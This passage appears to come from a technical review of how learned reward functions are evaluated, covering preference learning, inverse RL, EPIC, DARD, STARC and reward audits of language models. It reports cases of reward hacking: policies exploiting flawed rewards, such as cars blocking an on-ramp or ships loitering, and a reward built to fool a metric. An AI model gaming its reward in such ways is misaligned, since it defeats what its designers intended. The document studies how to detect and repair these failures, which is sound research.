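Each learned reward gave its own failing policy a higher return than it gave the successful one, so bad policy training doesn't explain the difference. In the feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward therefore favored a lower *signed* difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, which is lower still when the spoon is behind the person's head. On the test trajectories, this worked almost as well as favoring a short distance, and the problem appeared only when a policy was optimized for the learned reward.

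These rewards were learned from comparisons, but the same mechanism applies to demonstrations. Demonstrations of carrying a cup would also leave out strange paths no sensible person would take. A linear reward with four well-chosen features can go wrong in fewer ways than a neural network, and Tien and colleagues found that removing irrelevant features greatly improved performance in the reaching task.

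A policy trained alongside the learned reward can score well even when that reward trains new policies poorly. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues froze learned rewards and used them to train new policies from scratch (*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, 2023). In HalfCheetah, a running task, training the original policy for longer between rounds of preference comparisons, with the number of comparisons fixed, raised its true return but lowered that of the new policies.

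Their explanation is that a well-trained policy produces mostly good trajectories, so the reward gets little training on bad ones. The original policy no longer visits bad states, but a new policy starts in them and needs the reward to guide it out. This is plausible, although they didn't see this effect of longer training in a small grid environment, and the true reward in HalfCheetah is unusually simple. In a different grid task, averaging five separately trained rewards eliminated the failures, probably because the five networks rarely made the same large error where they had no data.

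The pool score avoids one part of this problem because it does not involve the original policy, but it never tests whether the reward can guide a learner out of a bad state.

Linear MaxEnt rewards can have this problem too. *Does Latent Context Help?* (Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,186 Arctic voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers to compare a linear reward, fitted with the causal entropy method, with versions of AIRL. Routes calculated from the linear reward were the most realistic, while AIRL's were 12 to 14 times too long. But when the researchers froze each reward and trained a new policy on it, the linear reward did worst. The share of voyages that reached their destination peaked at 38.5% and then fell to 17.5% as training continued, because the policy learned to loiter in areas with high reward. A new policy trained on AIRL's reward arrived 59% of the time, and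 one trained on the state-only reward from the original version of AIRL arrived 81% of the time.

The study's three tests, predicting the next move, producing realistic routes and training a new policy, therefore ranked the rewards differently. The study had no known true reward, and its training results apply to one simulator and one learning algorithm. The failure is fairly easy to explain. If being in a good area earns reward at every step, arriving stops that reward, so a policy can earn more by delaying arrival. The 21-state coffee trajectories can't show this kind of failure because they all have the same length.

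Retraining is also an imperfect test, because its result depends on the learning algorithm. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied a small grid world where an agent has to keep itself fed and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. They trained agents with 5,196 different reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did at the real task. Changing only the discount factor or the learning rate produced almost unrelated rankings, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. They measured performance throughout training, so the rankings partly reflect how quickly agents learned. Still, a pool score has the advantage of not depending on these settings.

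### Repairing a reward that gets exploited

If optimization reveals mistakes that ordinary samples don't, the obvious remedy is to optimize, look at what happens, and correct the reward. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) automate this. They start with a reward that a person has written and repeat three steps:

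1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Ask for preferences between its trajectories and those of a reference policy, such as an imitation of a few human drivers.
3. Learn a correction to add to the original reward.

If the original reward ranks a pair of trajectories wrongly, the method favors lowering the reward of the worse trajectory over raising the reward of the better one. This makes sense if most exploited errors are overestimates of the reward.

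The reward repair method was tested on four simulated problems where the original reward leads to bad behavior. In the traffic problem, for example, rewarding average speed teaches autonomous cars to block a highway on-ramp so that nobody else can merge. Policies trained on the repaired rewards matched or outperformed those from every alternative tested, and outperformed the reference policy in all four problems. New policies trained from scratch on the repaired rewards also did well, so the repairs didn't help only the policy that had exposed the errors. With longer training, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic problems. It eventually got worse in a problem about giving insulin to a diabetes patient, because further optimization exposed errors that the repair hadn't corrected.

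The study simulated the preferences from the true reward, so it doesn't show how well people would spot these errors. A blocked on-ramp may be easy to spot, but a subtly harmful insulin policy could be much harder.

Dandapanthula and colleagues try to find the errors before the final optimization by collecting expert labels on outputs that optimization could plausibly make common. They call this *envelope sampling*. In one example from their simple model, 100 different bad outputs together make up 0.1% of the original model's output. About 1,500 envelope samples then give at least a 95% chance of correcting every error, while 71,000 ordinary samples can leave enough errors for strong optimization to exploit. In an experiment on writing clinical notes, envelope samples also reduced reward hacking, but ordinary samples did not. The method assumes that the judge is already fairly close to the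 truth, which usually can't be verified in advance.

For robots, the equivalent would be to use a planner to find paths under the learned reward, add them to the test pool, and score them with the ground-truth reward. This takes little effort when the experimenter has written the ground-truth reward. It isn't necessary if the robot in use will only choose among paths from the same generator, because the original pool already resembles the paths it will choose from.

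### Averages hide rare harm

The score averages 20 true returns, so replacing one excellent path with the worst in the pool lowers it by at most 1/20, or 0.05. A score of 0.86 instead of 0.91 could mean that all 20 paths are slightly worse than the best available, or that one of them ruins the laptop. Reporting the lowest of the 20 returns would distinguish these cases.

The ground-truth reward can also hide harm because it sums features over time. Suppose each feature is scaled from 0 to 1, as in the first example, and two paths differ only in their distance from the laptop. One carries the cup directly over the laptop for two of its 21 states and stays as far away as possible for the rest, so it loses 2 points. The other keeps the distance feature at 0.8 throughout and loses 21 × 0.2 = 4.2 points. The path over the laptop therefore scores higher under the equal-weight reward, though most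 owners would prefer the other. Better learning or averaging would not reveal this disagreement, because the normalized score takes the ground-truth reward as correct.

### Whose ground truth?

The experimenter writes the true reward, and experts often write rewards that don't capture what they intended. Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning to write a reward for the food and water task. Each chose only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. The rewards led to the right optimal behavior 83% of the time when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% of the time when they were in opposite corners.

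Most participants rated how good each situation was, without considering how the ratings would add up. One gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and 1 for being neither. If the food is nine steps from the water, the best policy under these sensible-looking ratings is to keep drinking and never eat. Walking to the food earns about 9 × 0.3 = 2.7, eating until thirst returns earns about 10, and walking back hungry and thirsty loses 9. That is 3.7 points over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, while staying at the water earns up to 0.3 per step.

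An experimenter who used this reward as the ground truth would give a high score to a learned reward that starves the agent. The coffee reward may be less prone to this error because its trajectories are short and equally long, but its weights are still a choice. In the first example, the detour beats the direct path 53 to 50 when all the weights are 1. If the laptop's weight is 0.5, the direct path wins 48 to 47.5. A participant who thinks the laptop matters half as much as the other features would be right to demonstrate the direct path, but would get a lower score than for the detour if the ground truth weights all features equally.

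In the user study, Merker and colleagues asked participants for a demonstration that "explicitly focuses on just what the robot doesn't understand". That is a good way to teach one feature, but it doesn't show how participants would carry their own coffee. The score therefore measures how well the demonstrations help recover the assigned reward, not how well the robot learns what the participant wants.

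The learner also receives exactly the four features that the ground truth uses, so it doesn't have to find out what matters, which is one of the hardest parts of the real problem. If participants also cared about how fast the cup moved, neither the learned reward nor the ground truth could represent that, and the score would be the same whether the robot moved the cup slowly or dangerously fast.

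The best reply is that a controlled comparison needs a known target. Despite their criticisms, Wilde and Alonso-Mora say that developing reward-learning algorithms requires experiments with a known true reward, because a real user's reward is generally unknown. If participants pursued their own goals, a difference between two ways of asking for demonstrations might come from those goals instead of from how they were asked. Assigning everyone the same objectives removes much of that uncertainty. A bad result is also informative, since a method that can't recover a simple reward from the right features is unlikely to do better with a complicated one.

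This justifies assigning a target, but not relying on only one. Merker and colleagues could rescore the rewards already learned under many other weightings of the four features, without collecting new demonstrations. If explanations still scored higher when the laptop counted twice as much as the table, or half as much, the result would depend much less on the decision to set every weight to 1.

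## Other tests of a learned reward

Rescoring under other weightings still uses only the 20 trajectories that the learned reward ranks highest. An experimenter who knows the true reward can also compare it directly with the learned reward, and some tests don't require the true reward.

### Comparing the weights

If both rewards are linear in the same features, the simplest comparison is the cosine of the angle between the learned weights θ and the true weights θ*:

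cosine = θ·θ* / (|θ| |θ*|)

where |θ| is the length of the list θ. The cosine is 1 when all the weights are in the right proportions and −1 when they are exactly reversed. It ignores the overall size of the weights, which a fit often can't determine anyway.

Robotics papers often call this number "alignment". The name can be confusing, because in AI safety the word means that a system does what people want. Here it describes the angle between two lists of numbers, one of which the experimenter usually chose.

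The cosine doesn't depend on the pool, on k or on a planner, so it can reveal errors that the pool hides. Suppose the true weights are all 1 and the learned reward gets three of them right but gives the laptop zero. In the earlier illustration, this error lowered the normalized score only from 0.91 to 0.86. It lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.87, which is no better than guessing, because four weights drawn at random between 0 and 1 have an average cosine of about 0.88 with the true weights. Like the normalized score, the cosine is hard to interpret without its value for a random guess.

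The cosine also depends on units. If we measure a feature in centimeters instead of meters, its weight becomes a hundred times smaller in both lists, so even a large relative error in that weight barely changes the cosine.

A more basic problem is that weights affect behavior only through the trajectories available. In Wilde and Alonso-Mora's path example, estimates A and B both have a cosine of 0.98 with the user's weights, but for the first goal B loses more than six times as much as A. Over 1,000 combinations of users and tasks, the average correlation between cosine and relative reward was 0.41 for path planning and 0.45 for both driving and serving drinks. Individual correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.96. In some easy tasks, almost any weights with a cosine above 0.5 led to nearly optimal behavior, while in some hard ones, weights with a cosine of 0.95 could still produce very poor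 behavior.

They also prove that the loss has no upper limit unless the cosine is exactly 1. For example, true weights of (0.5, 0.5) and learned weights of (0.51, 0.49) have a cosine of 0.9998. Suppose the robot must choose between a path with features (0, 0) and one with features (50k, −52k). The learned return of the second path is 25.5k − 25.48k = 0.02k, so the robot takes it and the user loses k points, where k can be as large as we like.

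This worst case requires unbounded features. If each feature in the coffee task is scaled from 0 to 1, its total over 21 states is at most 21, so with four weights of 1, two returns can differ by at most 84. The loss is then at most 84 times the sine of the angle between the learned and true weights. For a cosine of 0.98, this guarantees a loss of no more than about 17 points, which is a weak bound because sensible paths may differ by only a few points.

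### Predicting choices

The *pairwise win rate* is the share of trajectory pairs that the learned reward ranks correctly. Random guessing gives 50%. Hwang and colleagues use it as their main measure. They draw the pairs from a test set and use the ground-truth reward to determine the correct order.

Unlike the normalized score, the win rate depends on the whole ranking. In the pool of ten, 43 of the 45 pairs have different true returns. If a learned reward puts the trajectories worth 65 and 60 at the top and ranks the other eight correctly, its win rate is 41/43, or 95%. If it reverses the order of those eight, its win rate is 15/43, or 35%. The normalized score is 0.78 in both cases.

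A person's own choices can replace the ground-truth reward. The researcher shows someone pairs of paths, asks which they prefer, and counts how often the learned reward agrees. If the person cares about how fast a cup moves, and neither the learned reward nor the ground-truth reward includes speed, the agreement rate will fall. People sometimes contradict themselves, so even a perfect reward won't reach 100%, but asking some questions twice shows roughly how high the rate could go.

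The win rate counts every mistake equally, even when the two paths are nearly as good as each other. It also depends on which pairs the researcher chooses. Pairs with the same start and goal are the most relevant, because those are the choices a robot faces. A high win rate on ordinary trajectories doesn't rule out rare errors that optimization will exploit. In the robot feeding task, for example, a policy trained on a reward with 97.6% accuracy often failed.

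*Held-out likelihood* is the average log probability that the fitted model gives to choices or demonstrations left out of the fitting. For a choice between paths A and B, the usual model, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, trace back to economics and psychology, is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Suppose a person chooses between two similar options ten times and picks A eight times. A reward that puts A ahead by 1.39 points predicts A with 80% probability and has an average log probability of −0.50. A reward that puts A ahead by 5 points predicts A with 99.3% probability and averages −1.01, which is worse than the −0.69 for a coin flip. Both rewards have a win rate of 80%. Unlike the normalized score and the cosine, the likelihood can therefore detect a reward whose weights are too large for how consistently the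 person chooses.

The likelihood of a held-out demonstration depends on the partition function Z, which is hard to estimate. If the sampled paths include no good alternatives, the estimate of Z is too low and the estimated likelihood is too high. The model's probabilities for a pair of paths involve only two terms, so comparing pairs doesn't require Z.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora consider both measures suitable for user studies because neither requires the true weights. They add that both measures are indirect and depend on the questions in the test set.

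Hwang and colleagues also add random noise to the parts of the state that don't matter for an instruction and measure how much the reward varies. This can expose a reward that depends on the position of the table, for example, when the person asked only about the laptop. The test requires knowing which parts of the state are irrelevant. The result also depends on the reward's scale, because halving a reward cuts this variance to a quarter without changing any behavior.

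### EPIC: removing shaping before comparing

A win rate doesn't measure how large an error is, and the cosine works only for linear rewards. We could compare the values of any two rewards, such as a neural network and a formula, but potential shaping makes this comparison misleading. In the laptop example, the true and shaped rewards lead to the same behavior, but their values for the four possible steps have a correlation of −0.73.

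Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, solve this with a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It takes the two rewards and a *coverage distribution*, which says how often to sample each possible step from a state s through an action a to a next state s′:

1. **Remove shaping.** Replace each reward R with

   C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

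   where E is the average over a random action A and two independent random states S and S′.
2. **Correlate.** Draw steps from the coverage distribution and compute the Pearson correlation ρ between the two converted rewards.
3. **Convert to a distance.** The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

The first step works because a potential that lowers the reward for leaving a state also lowers the average reward for leaving it by the same amount, so subtracting the average cancels the change. In the laptop example, with both positions equally likely, the average reward for leaving the far position is 1 under the true reward and −10 under the shaped one. After conversion, both rewards are 0.45 for any step that ends far from the laptop and −0.45 for any step that ends near it, so their correlation is 1 and the distance between them is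 0.

If a reward depends only on the current state, as in the coffee task, the formula reduces to γ times the difference between the next state's reward and the average reward. EPIC then measures how well the learned and true rewards correlate across states. When the features vary independently and by equal amounts, this correlation equals the cosine similarity between the learned and true weights. Otherwise, an error in a weight counts for more if its feature varies more, which removes the dependence on units. Merker and colleagues could therefore calculate a version of EPIC from the states already in their test pool.

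EPIC also comes with a guarantee. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the regret from following the best policy for the learned reward is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K is the largest factor by which the best policy for either reward makes some step more common than the coverage distribution does. The bound holds even in an environment with new dynamics, which a score from a single pool can't offer. But it is usually very loose. If ‖R‖ is about as large as the largest single reward, the bound is below the worst possible loss only when the distance is under 1/(8K). With 100 states, four actions and uniform coverage, K can be as high as 40,000, which would require a distance below about 0.000003.

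### How much depends on coverage

To test how useful EPIC is, Gleave and colleagues learned rewards in a simulated maze and then trained new policies on each one, both in that maze and in another where the wall had moved. They computed EPIC using steps from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Distance, random steps | Distance, expert steps | Distance, mixture | Return, same maze | Return, changed maze |
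|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a small EPIC distance from the true reward corresponds to a good return in both mazes. The policies trained alongside the AIRL rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward. Testing those policies would therefore not have revealed the problem with the rewards, whereas EPIC revealed it without any new training.

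Mirage is a reward designed to fool the test. It equals the true reward everywhere except at a spot behind the wall, where it gives more reward than the goal does. The random policy rarely reaches this spot and the expert policy almost never does, so Mirage looks nearly perfect under either policy. The mixture does reach it, which is a good argument for broad coverage, but in a real application nobody knows where such a spot is.

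EPIC can also compare learned rewards with each other when no true reward is available. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a large cluster of similar rewards, learned with different methods or data, is more likely to be correct. Such agreement is weaker evidence if every method assumes the same model of the person, since the rewards could all be wrong in the same way.

### What DARD and STARC change

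EPIC's first step averages over random pairs of states, including pairs that no action connects. For example, a robot might be on one side of a room in s and on the other side in s′. The training data contain no such jumps, so the learned reward's values for them are arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). Like EPIC, DARD removes shaping and computes a correlation, but it draws next states from a model of the environment, so nearly all the steps are physically possible.

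In a simulated task where an arm reaches for a target, policies trained on a reward fitted to labels had an average return of 82.3, about the same as the 82.4 for policies trained on the true reward. Policies trained on a reward fitted to preferences averaged only 32.8. Measured on steps from a random policy, the EPIC distance wrongly placed the preference reward closer to the true reward (0.165) than the label reward (0.182). The DARD distance ranked them correctly, with 0.064 for the preference reward and 0.050 for the label reward, though this gap is small given the large difference in returns.

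DARD assumes the dynamics won't change much after testing. Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD works badly when neighboring steps have nearly equal rewards, because it then mostly compares noise. That could be a problem for a robot arm that moves a cup slightly at each step under a smooth reward.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that EPIC and DARD remove shaping but leave another harmless difference, which is how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes. Their STARC metrics (Standardised Reward Comparison) remove both. One version replaces the reward of each action with

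E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

where S′ is the random next state and V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. It then divides the result by its overall size and measures the distance between the two rewards.

The main advantage is a stronger guarantee. Suppose the learned reward ranks one policy at least as high as another. The true return lost by switching to the policy it ranks higher is at most

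U × distance × (highest − lowest true return of any policy)

for some constant U. Dividing by the range gives a loss of the same kind as in the min-max score, except that the range covers every policy in the environment instead of the trajectories in a pool. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound, so a large distance means that some such switch is costly. EPIC offers neither bound in this form. Its own bound involves the size of the reward, which can be large even when every policy earns nearly the same return.

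The guarantee covers all pairs of policies, so a reward with the right best policy can still be far from the true reward if it ranks two bad policies in the wrong order. This matters only if the robot will ever have to choose between them.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC metric built most like them. These correlations could depend heavily on how size and distance were measured. One change raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, and one lowered EPIC's to 0.052.

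With continuous states, the distance has to be estimated from samples, and noise inflates it. In an arm-reaching task, a shaped copy of the true reward had an estimated distance of 0.90 when it should have been 0. The true reward with its sign reversed had a distance of 1.71 when it should have been 2. The estimates still put the four rewards that the researchers compared with the true one in the right order. Reports of such a distance should include the value for a shaped copy of the true reward, as a reference for zero.

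### Testing what the robot would do

Suppose a person ranks three outcomes A, B, C from best to worst, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. A robot following the learned reward correctly chooses A until something blocks it, and then chooses C, the worst outcome. This example, from Gleave and colleagues, is a reason to test a learned reward in situations that differ from the training task.

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for a small set of questions, like a driving test, that can establish whether an agent's behavior agrees with a person's values. They prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions is enough to check this across infinitely many environments.

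An invented example with two features shows how this is possible. Both true weights are 1, and we accept any agent whose weights are both positive and differ by less than 25%. We ask the agent whether it prefers features (1, 0) to (0, 0.8), and whether it prefers (0, 1) to (0.8, 0). If it answers yes to both, then θ₁ > 0.8θ₂ and θ₂ > 0.8θ₁, which is exactly our condition for accepting it. The result holds in every environment with these features, assuming that the agent maximizes a linear reward and answers the way it would act. We also can't learn from questions about two features whether the agent cares about a third.

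When the true reward is unknown, the Bayesian method of Trinh and colleagues still gives an upper bound on normalized regret. Earlier bounds based on feature averages are much looser. In the small grids Trinh and colleagues used, a bound from Abbeel and Ng would require about 1.6 million demonstrations to guarantee a loss of at most 10% of the gap between random and optimal behavior.

The Bayesian method also worked when some demonstrations were bad. The robot's decision about whether it had seen enough stayed over 95% accurate until around 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. In a study with 11 people, whose demonstrations were suboptimal 8% to 14% of the time, the robot using the Bayesian method stopped after seeing actions in about a quarter of the states, compared with 45% to 69% for two simpler stopping rules. Participants rated how well the final policy matched what they had intended.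 The Bayesian method had the highest average ratings, 4.3 and 4.2 out of 5 in the two tasks, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Occasional mistakes are fairly easy to handle because the Boltzmann model allows for them, but it doesn't allow for a systematic bias such as impatience.

If the true reward is known, a tester can instead search for environments in which the learned reward fails. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest choosing test tasks this way because such tasks, unlike random ones, might provide a limit on the error in any task. For the coffee task, the tester could move the laptop around the table and record the position with the highest regret. The search covers only the changes it can make, so searching over laptop positions won't show what happens when there is a child's toy on the table.

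### Rewards recovered from language models

Researchers have begun to apply inverse reinforcement learning to language models, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) surveys this work. For a language model, a state is the text so far, an action is the next *token* (a word or part of one), and a trajectory is a complete response.

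The demonstrations can come from people. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to copy responses written by experts. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, this is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The log probability of each token equals its reward plus the change in a value function V. Over a whole response, the changes cancel except at the ends:

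ln P(response | prompt) = total reward − V(prompt)

The model's probabilities therefore rank responses to the same prompt by reward, but not responses to different prompts, because V(prompt) is unknown. The coffee pool has the same problem with paths between different starts and goals. A win rate should use pairs of responses to the same prompt.

The demonstrations can also come from a trained model whose goals someone wants to check. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's choices between responses, then train the language model to earn more of that reward. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) calls the opacity of this learned reward a key limitation and suggests probing it with inverse reinforcement learning. *IR³* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to audit a model. It reconstructs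 the objective the model acquired in training, then examines the recovered reward for features that correspond to reward hacking.

If the training reward is available, it can serve as the ground truth for the audit. Zeng and colleagues give the ideal result of training with a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the original model: each response's probability is multiplied by exp(reward/λ), and the results are rescaled. For two responses to one prompt, this means

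difference in reward = λ × difference in ln(new probability / old probability)

If training triples the probability of response A and leaves B's unchanged, and λ is 0.1, then A's reward should be 0.1 × ln 3 ≈ 0.11 higher. The auditor can compare such differences with the reward model's scores, using a win rate or a correlation. Some disagreement is normal because real training doesn't fully reach the optimum. *IR³* instead fits a separate reward network, because a reward computed from the model's probabilities is hard to break into parts. With either method, a close match shows that the audit can recover the training reward, but not that this reward was good.

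Often there is no ground-truth reward to compare with the recovered one. A company may not publish its reward model, and a model trained only by supervised fine-tuning never had one. The recovered reward can still be tested on how well it predicts held-out responses, or on whether it is useful for training. *Beyond Imitation* uses its recovered reward for further reinforcement learning. According to Zeng and colleagues, people or a judge model often evaluate models after RLHF by choosing between their responses and those of another model. The share of comparisons a model wins is also called a win rate, but it measures the trained model instead of the reward. A higher win rate could come from the extra training, so a fair test needs a second model that gets the same training with a different reward.

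### Which test detects what

| Test | Needs the true reward? | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized score | Yes | Poor choices from the pool | Wrong weights that barely change the top 20 |
| Cosine of weights | Yes | A neglected feature, even if the pool hardly tests it | Whether the error affects behavior |
| Pairwise win rate | No, if a person makes the choices | Bad rankings outside the top 20; preferences the experimenter left out | Rare errors that optimization exploits |
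| Held-out likelihood | No | Weights that are too large or too small for the person's consistency | Wrong rewards that predict the same choices |
| EPIC | Yes | Errors on any step that the coverage distribution includes often enough | Errors on steps it rarely includes |
| DARD | Yes | Errors on possible steps, without false alarms from impossible ones | Errors that matter only if the dynamics change |
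| STARC | Yes | Any difference in how the rewards rank policies in one environment | Small differences, when noisy samples are used |
| Alignment verification | Yes, or a person's answers | Disagreements that would appear only in new environments | Agents that don't fit the assumed model |
| Bayesian regret bound | No | Too few or uninformative demonstrations | A wrong model of the person |
| Changed environments | Yes | Rewards that work only in the original layout | Failures in environments nobody tried |
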